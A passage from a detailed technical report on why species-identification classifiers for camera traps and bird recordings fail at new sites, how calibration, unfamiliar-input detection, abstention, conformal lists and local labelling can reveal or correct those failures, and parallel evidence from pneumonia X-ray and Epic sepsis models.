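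Correcting the scores with recordings from elsewhere had unpredictable results. Temperature scaling fitted on the Pennsylvania recordings reduced the error in AudioProtoPNet's scores on the coffee farms from 11.7 points to 0.2. In Peru, the model went from 6.2 points overconfident to 6.6 points underconfident, and in Hawaii its error grew from 1.2 points to 12.4. Without labels from the new place, a user couldn't know whether the correction had made the scores better or worse.

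The usual error measures can also hide overconfidence in the detections that ecologists keep. A plot of scores against accuracy for a third model, ConvNeXt, suggested overconfidence on both Neotropical collections, while the signed error suggested underconfidence. Schwinger and colleagues attribute this to the very uneven spread of scores, but leave a full explanation to later work. Suppose that 9,900 windows have an average score of 0.001 for a bird that calls in 1% of them, and another 100 windows have an average score of 0.8 but contain the bird only 40% of the time. The signed error is about −0.005, which indicates slight underconfidence. An ecologist using a threshold of 0.5 would see only the 100 windows, and 60 of those detections would be wrong.

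### Flagging unfamiliar animals

One proposed warning is a second number that measures how unfamiliar an input looks. The software flags anything above a cut-off as a possible unlisted species. The simplest version flags pictures whose highest softmax score is low. Another, the energy score, uses the logarithm of the sum of e^z over all species, where z is the model's raw number for each species. This keeps information about the overall size of the raw numbers, which softmax discards. For the raw numbers 2, 1 and 0, this logarithm is 2.4, and for −8, −9 and −10 it is −7.6.

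The usual measure of success is the chance that a randomly chosen unlisted animal looks more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen listed one. A coin toss gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Chen and colleagues compared 38 methods on moths from three regions. These are the results for the simplest version:

| Unlisted animals | Northeastern North America | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|
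| Moths from the same area | 86.7% | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| Moths from Australia | 93.6% | 93.2% | 88.0% |
| Other insects and arachnids | 94.3% | 94.5% | 89.0% |

Local species were the hardest to flag in all three regions, probably because many belong to the same genus as a listed moth. The Central American classifier did no worse on these, though it had only 72,188 training pictures against 870,336 for the North American one. It did worse on the easier groups. Most of the complicated methods did no better than the simple one on local moths. The detector relied more on the moth than on the background. On a subset of the pictures, hiding the moth cut its success from 80% to 47%, while hiding the background cut it only to 76%.

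The newest method, described in *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trains the classifier with extra moth species that are not on its list and links each one to the listed species it most resembles. For each new picture, the software checks, among other things, whether the moth looks more like one of these extra species than like the listed species the classifier chose. This raised the result for local Central American moths to 95.8%.

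Tan and colleagues also tested it on 197 pictures that Chen's team had collected on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. These show 133 unlisted species, dozens of them probably new to science. It scored 96.1%, but a cut-off that caught 95% of the unlisted moths also flagged 16.1% of the listed ones. The flags are therefore more reliable where unlisted moths are common. If the 197 pictures were mixed with the 18,163 test pictures of listed moths, the software would flag about 3,100 pictures to find 187 unlisted moths, so 94% of the flags would be false alarms. If half of the moths at a trap were unlisted, which is plausible with a list of only 636 species, about 86% of the flags would be right.

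Adding the location of each picture improved Tan and colleagues' results on the main test but slightly worsened them on the Panamanian pictures. All the pictures in the benchmark are high-resolution, and Chen and colleagues note that pictures from automatic moth traps are often less clear.

Detection of unfamiliar inputs can fail in the same places as classification. In *SatoyamaCT*, the detector based on the highest score reached 96% in Mie and 84% in Shizuoka but only 66% in Wakayama, even though the classifier had trained on other pictures from the same regions. Its combined result was 82.5%, so a project in Wakayama that relied on that figure would have expected a much better detector than it got.

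### Abstaining

Software can also abstain, which means that it answers only when its score is high enough and leaves the rest to a person. TropiCam-AI's fallback to genus or family is a partial form of abstention, and language models face the same choice between guessing and declining to answer. The less often a model answers, the fewer errors it should make in the answers it gives. *SatoyamaCT* measures this by ranking the pictures in each region by score and keeping only the top share:

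| Share answered | Accuracy in Mie | Accuracy in Shizuoka | Accuracy in Wakayama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.9% | 81.6% | 59.3% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 86.9% | 62.9% |
| 70% | 94.8% | 95.1% | 71.7% |
| 50% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 81.5% |

The scores were still useful in Wakayama. The classifier was right 81.5% of the time on the half of the pictures with the highest scores and, by subtraction, about 37% of the time on the other half. But its accuracy on the higher-scoring half was lower than its overall accuracy in Mie.

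If experts correctly identified every picture the software left to them, reviewing 10% of the pictures in Mie would make about 90% of the final labels right. In Wakayama, reviewing 10% would make only 67% right, and experts would have to review about half of the pictures to reach 91%. A team that based its staffing on the Mie results would therefore badly underestimate the work in Wakayama.

With a fixed cut-off, a large number of pictures flagged for review can be a warning, because more pictures should fall below the cut-off at a difficult site. A small number is less informative, since the model could be accurate or confidently wrong. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a model for British animals, reports its confidence scores and the share of pictures flagged for review instead of its accuracy against human labels. It acknowledges that its results don't show how the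 model will perform at a new site.

### Lists with a guaranteed error rate

In conformal prediction, a tool gives a short list of species instead of one answer, with a guarantee about how often the right one is on the list. For a 90% guarantee, a team could label 99 pictures from a site, note the score the classifier gave the right species in each, and sort the scores from highest to lowest. For each new picture, the software then lists every species that scores at least as high as the 90th score.

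If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99, its correct species is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. The 90% chance holds for any classifier, but a poor one produces longer lists, such as a list of twelve monkeys that it can't tell apart.

The guarantee fails at a new site because the right species may tend to score lower there, so it is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If the right species scores below the old cut-off in 30% of cases, 30% of the lists will omit it, and this may not be apparent from the lists. If the classifier gives a hare a score of 0.97 for sika deer, all other species share at most 0.03, so with a cut-off of 0.1 the list would contain only "sika deer", as if the identification were certain. A species missing from the classifier's labels can never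 appear on the list.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes a correction that uses unlabelled pictures from the new place to estimate how the scores have shifted and adjust for the change. Its tests on iWildCam use 300 labelled pictures from one set of cameras and 300 unlabelled ones from other cameras, then check the resulting lists of candidate species on 10,000 more pictures. One version of the test also changes how common each species is. The correction is attractive for remote sites because unlabelled pictures are easy to collect, but it still assumes that the right species is among those the classifier can name.

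Even at a familiar site, the guarantee holds only on average across species. Suppose 95% of a project's pictures show a common plant and 5% show a rare relative. If the lists include the right name for 94% of the common plant's pictures but only 14% of the rare one's, they still meet the 90% target. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) discusses this problem for Pl@ntNet. When two species look alike and one has far more training pictures, the classifier may always give the rarer one a low score, so standard lists leave it out. The paper's methods are meant to produce lists that cover rare species better without becoming too long to use.

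### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest way to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled pictures is to average its confidence scores, because a calibrated model's average score equals its accuracy. In Wakayama, this estimate would have been off by at most 9 percentage points before temperature scaling, but by up to 15 afterwards. *Agreement-on-the-Line* and *ALSA* present more elaborate methods, but these also depend on assumptions about how the new data differ.

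No method that uses only a model's outputs can rule out every kind of error. Suppose a classifier reports 1,000 red brockets in each of two forests, with the same confidence scores. In the first forest, all 1,000 are red brockets. In the second, 400 are grey brockets, which aren't on the classifier's species list and which it can't tell from red brockets. The outputs are identical, but the classifier's accuracy is 100% in the first forest and 60% in the second. Comparing several models trained on the same list wouldn't help, because they would agree on the wrong name.

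### Errors that warnings can and can't catch

The warnings work best on animals that are hard to see or unlike anything on the list:

| Error | Likely score | What could reveal it without local labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name for a blurred or partly hidden animal | Low | Abstention, or a long list of possible species |
| Unlisted animal unlike any listed species | Varies | Unfamiliar-input detection |
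| Unlisted animal similar to a listed one | Often high | Unfamiliar-input detection, some of the time |
| Confident wrong name for a listed species | High | Only implausible results, such as a bird far outside its range |
| Call that scored below the threshold | None in the output | A second run with a lower threshold |
| Species that the range filter removed | None in the output | A second run without the filter |
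| Call or animal that the model doesn't recognise at all | None in the output | Nothing |

A second run with a lower threshold produces extra detections that someone has to check. It will still miss a call if the model gives the right species a score near zero.

Neither the output nor its score reveals the confident wrong names and the unrecognised calls. People can find these silent failures only by checking against correct labels. Pérez-Granados reaches a similar conclusion from the worldwide BirdNET project, finding that better settings help but that species and regions differ so much that expert annotation remains essential.

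Of the two kinds of silent failure, false detections take much less work to find than missed species. An expert could expose the false woodcocks in Taiwan by listening to 50 clips, which would take half an hour at most. When the software never reports a species, there are no clips to check, so somebody has to annotate whole recordings without knowing which of them, if any, contain the bird.

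## How much local labelling is needed

Checking detections takes little time compared with most fieldwork. Sethi and colleagues took 20 to 30 minutes to check 50 detections of each species. At 25 minutes each, the 16 species they checked in Brazil would take about 7 hours. The 245 species that De Araújo expects 25 recorders in Pará to pick up in a day would take about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The second figure is partly hypothetical, because many of those species would never produce 50 detections to check.

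Other projects have been much slower. Clapp, Tingley and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Acoustic Data as Phenological Distributions*, checked 200 BirdNET detections for each of 29 species in Olympic National Park, in the northwestern United States. This took about 160 hours, or 5.5 hours per species. They spent about 100 seconds on each clip, roughly three times as long as Sethi and colleagues, perhaps partly because the reviewer also recorded the type of sound. At that rate, 245 species would take about 1,350 hours.

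The amount of labelling also rises with the number of sites. *Phenological shifts of low-latitude frogs over 15 years* describes checking 200 detections per species at every site and setting a separate threshold for each species at each site. For sixteen species at ten sites, that would mean checking 32,000 clips, or about 270 hours of work at 30 seconds each.

### What fifty checks can tell

If 45 of 50 randomly chosen detections are correct, the measured precision is 90%, but another 50 would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives the plausible range:

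limits = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured precision, n is the number of clips, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Clips checked | Correct | 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 800 | 720 | 88% to 92% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval for precision takes about four times as many clips. Fifty clips are too few to distinguish 85% precision from 90%, but enough to identify a detector that doesn't work. If 4 of 50 are correct, the upper limit of the interval is 19%.

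An ecologist could save time by first listening to ten clips per species and dropping any species with five or fewer correct identifications. A species with a true precision of 90% would fail this test about once in 600 tries. The remaining time could go to the species whose precision is in doubt.

### Calls that nobody detected

Checking detections, however many, cannot show how many calls the software missed. Suppose BirdNET reports 200 detections for each of two birds, and 180 of each are correct. If one bird called 400 times and the other 4,000 times, recall is 45% for the first and 4.5% for the second, even though checking the detections gives the same result for both.

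Measuring recall requires listening to whole recordings. If a species is present in one three-second window in a thousand, finding 50 examples takes about 50,000 windows, or 42 hours of listening. If BirdNET detected 23 of those 50 examples, its estimated recall would be 46%, with a 95% confidence interval from 33% to 60%. At the same rate, all 73.6 hours of Ruiz and colleagues' Colombian recordings would contain only about 88 windows with the species.

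However, a listener who knows all the local birds can annotate every species in the same 42 hours, while checking detections takes more work with each added species.

Navine, Denton and colleagues (2024), in *All Thresholds Barred*, propose a cheaper method that samples windows from the whole range of scores. They rank every window by its score for one species and divide the ranking into the lowest half, the next quarter, the next eighth and the top eighth. An expert then checks 50 random windows from each group. This invented example shows the calculation:

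| Group | Share of all windows | Checked windows with the bird | Estimated share of all windows that have the bird and are in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest half | 50% | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Next quarter | 25% | 1 of 50 | 0.5% |
| Next eighth | 12.5% | 5 of 50 | 1.25% |
| Top eighth | 12.5% | 40 of 50 | 10% |

The bird is present in an estimated 11.75% of windows. If the threshold were set to keep only the top-scoring eighth of windows, precision would be 80%. Correct detections would then make up 10% of all windows, so recall would be 10 ÷ 11.75, or 85%. The expert estimated both precision and recall from 200 clips.

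Navine and colleagues tried this on 17.5 hours of Hawaiian recordings that experts had already annotated. They estimated that the Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi, a small forest bird, was present in 33% of windows, compared with 38% in the annotations. For the ʻōmaʻo, a thrush, the estimate was 20% and the annotated figure was 15.5%. For a rare petrel, they checked 800 windows instead of 200, and both figures were 0.9%.

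The method doesn't work as well for very rare birds. Even if 50 windows from the lowest half contain no calls, the true rate there could still be almost 6%, which would be 3% of all windows. For a bird that calls in one window in a thousand, that uncertainty is about 30 times the rate being measured.

Estimates for a whole project also don't transfer reliably to its individual sites. When Navine and colleagues applied the project-wide shares to single sites, they estimated that the ʻamakihi was present in 12% to 26% of windows at three sites where it was absent. An alternative calculation correctly gave zero at those sites, but gave 99% at a fourth site where the true figure was 75%.

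### Training a classifier on a frozen model

Measuring errors doesn't correct them. The cheapest way to do that is to leave a model such as Perch frozen, meaning unchanged, and train a small classifier on its features, the numbers it computes for each window of sound. Perch computes 1,280 of them:

raw score = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂ + … + w₁₂₈₀ × x₁₂₈₀ + b

Perch supplies the x values, and training sets only the 1,280 weights w and the constant b. A few dozen examples may be enough, since Perch has already learned to separate thousands of bird sounds. *Perch 2.0* points out that a project can calculate the x values for its recordings once and reuse them for every new species.

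*The Search for Squawk* (Dumoulin, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) describes a labelling system in which the user starts with one recording of the target call. The software finds the audio windows with the most similar features, and the user marks them right or wrong. The software then trains a classifier on these labels, and the classifier proposes more windows to mark. Training usually takes less than a minute, and a personal computer can search about 1,500 hours of audio per second.

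In a test on a common bird in Hawaii, scanning seven hours of recordings by eye and ear took over four hours and produced 137 examples. Checking 500 search results from the same recordings took under 20 minutes and produced 472. Dumoulin and colleagues calculate that the search was 43 times faster per example. The two counts may not be fully comparable, since one marked song can span several five-second windows.

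The team also used the system for three birds on Christmas Island, a remote rainforest island in the Indian Ocean. They had no recordings of the island's goshawk to start from, so they searched with calls of the similar-sounding Brown Goshawk. Each classifier took between 25 and 43 minutes of expert time. For all three species, an audio window with the bird had at least a 95% chance of scoring higher than one without it.

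A high ranking score doesn't guarantee high precision for a rare bird, and a search that starts from known calls may never find an unfamiliar dialect. The system also performed worse where similar species live together. For adults of the ʻalawī, a Hawaiian honeycreeper, the ranking score was only 83%, but the 100 highest-scoring windows were all correct, so a team that checked only those would have thought the classifier was nearly perfect.

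The closest test to Neotropical conditions is a simulation on annotated recordings of Colombian frogs. Features from models trained on bird sounds worked better on the frogs than features from models trained on YouTube audio. The simulation took its labels from existing annotations, so it doesn't include the mistakes a tired listener would make.

Results are weaker when good examples are scarce. In *Circadian rhythms and the use of transfer learning*, Nguyen Chi, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on BirdNET's features to detect the crested argus, a critically endangered pheasant of Vietnam and Laos that BirdNET doesn't list. BirdNET does list a close relative, the great argus, but it detected none of the crested argus calls under that label.

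The best training set had 31 clear calls and 390 clips of background noise. It worked better than a set of 104 calls that included faint ones, and the team attributes the improvement to removing the poor recordings. On eight hours of test recordings from the same reserve, precision was 0.72, recall 0.67 and F1 0.70. The test contained only 22 calls, so the true recall could plausibly be from about 0.47 to 0.84.

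The paper's abstract calls this performance acceptable, but its discussion says the small training set did not produce acceptable performance. The evidence better supports the discussion. With a different training setup, the team found a score above which a detection had a 95% chance of being correct, so the classifier could still help confirm that the bird uses a site.

### StreamTrap: when more labels make a model worse

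Training more of the network can reduce accuracy. Jeon and colleagues compiled StreamTrap, a test that follows each of 546 camera traps from 17 datasets for at least six months. They divided each camera's pictures into periods of about 30 days. A model can train on all the labelled pictures up to a given date, and the test measures how well it identifies animals in the next period. Every model started as BioCLIP 2 and chose from a list of species known to occur at the site. Accuracy is averaged over species.

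Without any local training, BioCLIP 2 was more than 90% accurate at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% accurate at 162 others. Jeon and colleagues then tried several ways of adapting it at 20 cameras, which they chose to cover the range from good to poor. The table splits the 20 cameras by BioCLIP 2's original accuracy, and the averages come from the published results for each camera:

| Model | 12 cameras where BioCLIP 2 scored above 72% | 8 cameras where it scored below 72% | All 20 |
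|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2, no local training | 84.0% | 63.6% | 75.8% |
| Simple fine-tuning on all pictures so far | 54.9% | 50.7% | 53.2% |
| Improved fine-tuning on all pictures so far | 83.9% | 79.7% | 82.2% |
| Improved fine-tuning on pictures from all periods | 90.8% | 89.9% | 90.4% |

Simple fine-tuning lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras. Jeon and colleagues give two explanations. First, the two most common species at an average camera account for about 71% of the pictures, while the two rarest have about 49 pictures between them. A model trained on such an unbalanced collection tends to lose its earlier ability to recognise the rare species. Second, the animals and the scenery change from month to month, so the training pictures don't match those from the next period.

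A separate test on all 546 cameras shows that imbalance alone can make fine-tuning harmful. The team trained a model on pictures from every period, so it was not tested on a period it had not seen, and simple fine-tuning still did worse than no fine-tuning at 214 cameras.

The improved method combines two techniques. The first, LoRA, keeps the original network frozen and trains small add-on matrices, so it can't overwrite much of what the network has learned. In *DeepForestSound*, which uses the same technique on sound, it cuts the number of adjustable values from 88.3 million to about 1 million. The second technique, balanced softmax, changes the quantity that training tries to minimise:

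loss = −log(n of the right species × e^(z of the right species) ÷ the sum of n × e^z over all species)

Here z is a species' raw score and n is its number of training pictures. Suppose a camera has 900 pictures of agoutis and 9 of margays. In ordinary training, the network can reduce its loss by favouring agoutis whatever the picture shows. Balanced softmax already gives agoutis a hundredfold advantage in the formula, so the network has to learn what the animals look like. The software leaves out the counts when it identifies new pictures.

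Each technique alone improved accuracy by less than one percentage point in a test on 20 cameras, but together they helped substantially. With both, training on pictures from every period gave better results than the original model at 474 of the 546 cameras.

The gain in the realistic test came entirely from the eight cameras where BioCLIP 2 was weak. Average accuracy at the other twelve didn't change, and accuracy fell at five of them. A project should therefore measure the original model on local labels before deciding to retrain it. Jeon and colleagues tried to predict which cameras need retraining from the model's confidence scores, but many cameras didn't fit the pattern. They also tested simple rules for deciding whether to update a model in a given month, which did about as well as guessing.

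One round of labelling may not be enough. At eight cameras that ran for more than a year, a model that stopped local training after the first quarter of the periods scored 73.1% on later pictures, below the 76.2% of a model with no local training. Stopping after half the periods gave 77.8%, and stopping after three quarters gave 82.7%.

StreamTrap leaves out pictures in which the detector was unsure whether there was an animal, and scores species with fewer than ten pictures in a period separately. The main results therefore provide little evidence about the rarest animals. They also depend on someone having labelled every earlier training picture, which can mean thousands per camera.

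### Choosing settings for a region

Changing BirdNET's settings takes much less work than retraining it. *Optimization of passive acoustic bird surveys*, the worldwide study of these settings, recommends overlapping the three-second windows by two seconds instead of the default of no overlap. This consistently improved detection of both calls and species, but BirdNET has to process three times as many windows.

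BirdNET's sensitivity setting changes how readily it gives a weak match a high score, and the effect varied by region. The study recommends 0.5 for species lists and generally 1.5 for finding individual calls; the default is 1.0. Fairbairn and colleagues advise city recordists to keep the default because changing the setting made little difference in Munich. They also see little benefit in overlapping windows when a project combines several weeks of recordings.

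The worldwide values are reasonable starting points for someone with no labels, but they are averages. An ecologist in Peru can't tell whether the local optimum is higher or lower without annotated recordings from Peru.

A threshold carried over from another site can also create a false difference between the sites. In Navine and colleagues' Hawaiian data, a threshold that kept 38% of the ʻamakihi's calls across the whole project kept 50% of those at one dry, quiet forest site. If the bird had called equally often everywhere, it would have appeared about 30% more active there.

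Rumelt and colleagues guard against this in Peru by checking up to 30 detections of each species in each of ten elevation bands. That is at most 300 clips per species, which takes about two and a half hours at 30 seconds a clip. Spreading the checks across elevations is probably a better use of labelling time than checking 300 clips from one recorder.

### Statistical models that allow for errors

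Ecologists can also correct for errors after the software has run. Occupancy models, which estimate the share of sites that a species uses, allow for missed calls, but the standard version assumes that every detection is correct.

Suppose a monkey lives at 32 of 58 sites and the software raises a false alarm on 5% of nights at the other 26. Over ten nights, about 40% of the empty sites would have at least one false alarm. If the software also detects the monkey at every occupied site, the monkey will appear to live at about 42 sites instead of 32.

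False-positive occupancy models use one detection probability for occupied sites and another for empty sites. The models fit the data equally well if the occupied and empty sites swap roles, so the user has to specify that detections are more likely where the species is present.

*A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates* (Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues, 2025) tested these models on Yucatán black howler monkeys at 58 sites in Belize. The recorders were there to detect gunshots, and their software often misclassified howls as shots. The team trained a howler classifier mainly on 2,000 randomly chosen clips, then checked more than 4,200 clips by hand. Their best estimate was that the monkeys lived at 32 sites (55%).

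| Method | Extra clips checked | Estimated share of sites |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, highest-scoring clip from every third day | 580 | 57% |
| Standard model, random clip from every third day | 580 | 26% |
| False-positive model, detections above a threshold of 0.77 | None | 56% |
| False-positive model using raw scores | None | 72% |
| False-positive model using raw scores | 580 highest-scoring | 53% |
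| False-positive model using numbers of detections | None | 30% |

Listening to the highest-scoring clips confirmed monkeys at only 21 sites, which the standard model corrected to 57%. Listening to random clips confirmed them at just 5 sites, too few for the model to recover the true figure. The false-positive model in the third row did as well without extra checks, but it overestimated by up to 45 percentage points when the team lowered the threshold below 0.25. An ecologist without local labels wouldn't know which thresholds are safe.

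The comparison somewhat favours checking high-scoring clips, since the team's best estimate relied partly on those clips. Howler monkeys are also easy to detect because their calls carry more than a kilometre. Katsis and colleagues expect this method to need much more listening when the species is hard to detect or the classifier performs poorly.

### Expertise and time in the Neotropics

Checking a detection takes less skill than annotating a recording. A person who knows the great tinamou's whistle can check tinamou detections against reference recordings, but annotating an hour of Amazonian sound requires someone who can recognise several hundred species, often from a fragment of a call. Even Ruiz and colleagues' four specialists identified the species in fewer than half of the calls they marked. Three were from the Humboldt Institute in Bogotá and one from a museum at Louisiana State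 University, so much of the expertise was already in Colombia.

There seems to be no published survey of how many people in the region can do this work or how much time they have for it. Nguyen Chi and colleagues describe tropical areas as having many species but few experienced field researchers. In their project, a team in Vietnam made the recordings and marked the calls, and a co-author at Cornell sorted the clips used to train the best classifier.

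Computing can be another obstacle. Dumoulin and colleagues' small classifiers run on a desktop computer, but the team used a computing cluster to calculate the features for the Christmas Island recordings. *Zamba* (2025) describes a web service that lets ecologists train a camera-trap model on their own labelled pictures without writing code. Its starting model was trained on about 7 million pictures, about 80,000 of them from the Orinoquia region of Colombia. Users need an internet connection fast enough to upload their pictures, which many field stations may lack, and the paper doesn't report how much training on users' own pictures improves accuracy.

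Given these limits, a project has to decide what to spend its expert's time on. At the rates above, 40 hours of that time would pay for any one of the following:

| Task | What 40 hours covers |
|---|---|
| Checking 50 detections per species, at Sethi and colleagues' rate | 96 species |
| Checking 200 detections per species, at Clapp and colleagues' rate | 7 species |
| Training small classifiers, at the Christmas Island rate | 55 to 95 new calls |
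| Listening to complete recordings | About 48 examples of a bird that calls in one window in a thousand |

The first option is enough for a study of when common birds sing. A company that must show that a threatened antbird is absent from a drilling site needs the last option, and even then 40 hours may not be enough.

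## Medical and crop-mapping models used away from their training data

People use many kinds of software in places that supplied none of its training data, and some of it may fail the way species identification tools seem to. In this pattern, performance falls where training data are thin, average scores hide the drop, confidence scores don't fall with accuracy, and the errors can be found only with labels from the new place. A tool can have some of these problems without the others.

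Medical and crop-mapping models are a fair comparison with species identification models because they also sort inputs into fixed categories, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, or corn or soybeans. Researchers have tested both kinds on labelled data from new sites.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them at hospitals that had supplied no training images. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's hospital network. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

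| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did worse at the other's hospital. At Indiana, the differences from their home results were small enough to be due to chance, but only 39 of Indiana's X-rays showed pneumonia.

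The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled test X-rays, far above its score at either hospital alone. The pooled score was higher because 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1% of the NIH's. In roughly three quarters of all possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in the pooled test, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A model that recognises the hospital can rank all of those pairs correctly without examining the lungs. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

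Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used, among other things, the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image were enough on their own. Within Mount Sinai, a network perfectly separated ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. These cues resemble the background behind an animal in a camera-trap picture.

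To see how much the shortcut mattered, the team drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, but its split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
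| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, recognising the hospital gave no advantage, and the model performed as well in Indiana as at the hospitals where it was trained. The five models' ranking in Indiana was exactly the reverse of their ranking at the training hospitals. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray warn of this kind of inverse relation, and the experiment shows what caused it here. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they are based on 39 cases, so the ranking there may be partly due to chance.

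The model that Zech and colleagues trained on X-rays from two hospitals scored 0.815 at a new site, Indiana, and 0.733 and 0.805 at the two training hospitals taken separately, so it lost nothing at Indiana. Zech and colleagues treat the Indiana score as a loss because they compare it with 0.931, the model's score on the two training hospitals combined, which was not a good measure of how well it read X-rays.

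Each model's scores were poorly calibrated at the other hospital. When the Mount Sinai model scored NIH patients, the observed rate of pneumonia rose only about a twentieth as fast as the score, so the model was badly overconfident. When the NIH model scored Mount Sinai patients, the rate rose about ten times as fast as the score, so the model was badly underconfident. These errors are expected when the disease is 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH.

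Later work shows that a model's performance can drop even within its own hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on one collection from their institution and 0.67 on another that extended almost a year further into the pandemic.

### Spotting a model's own mistakes

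If a model's low confidence scores picked out its wrong answers, doctors could check those cases. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine ways of computing a confidence score on six sets of medical images, from colon tissue to retinas. One was the plain softmax score. Earlier researchers had shown that several of the others were better calibrated or better at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

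None of the methods consistently beat softmax at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Averaging several networks improved accuracy but didn't consistently make the remaining mistakes easier to find. All the methods did much better than chance, with an AUC above 0.75 on every dataset, but on most datasets they still missed a large share of the errors at a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers.

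Bernhardt and colleagues use a simulation to explain why better calibration needn't help identify wrong answers. Two models give identical answers, but the first model's confidence scores match its chance of being right, while the second squeezes the same scores into the range from 0.9 to 1. The calibration error is 0.02 for the first and 0.45 for the second, but both rank right answers above wrong ones equally often, with an AUC of 0.82. A doctor who reviews the lowest-scoring tenth of cases would see the same patients with either model.

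Only the colon images came from different clinical centres for training and testing, so the study doesn't show whether the scores can be used to detect problems at a new hospital. It does show that a method's success at flagging unfamiliar inputs is no evidence that it will catch ordinary mistakes.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk from the record. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, where Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 2021). The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of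 those patients developed sepsis.

Much of the gap came from differences in how each side defined sepsis and which scores it included. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. The fall to 0.63 is therefore a poor measure of how moving to a new hospital affects a model's performance.

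Comparisons between hospitals are better evidence. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* collects outside tests of the first version of the Epic sepsis model, with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

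The first sign of trouble came from nurses, who complained that there were too many sepsis alerts. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the pandemic, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The complaints showed that something had changed, but not whether the alerts were wrong, because even accurate alerts can be more than staff can handle when wards are full of very sick patients. The nurses also couldn't have noticed the patients the model missed. The 2021 study found 1,709 of them, 67% of all those with sepsis, although 60% of the 1,709 still got antibiotics in time, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

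Epic released a second version in 2022. It learns from each hospital's own records and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had first trained it on its own past patients:

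| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that finds 60% of cases | Precision at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the results were close to or above Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But the threshold needed to find 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 in Atlanta, so a threshold chosen at one site would have been badly wrong at the other.

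Wong and colleagues point out that the alerts may have inflated these figures, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that are part of the definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed steady after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. The study can't show how the model would perform without local training, because every site had trained it. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

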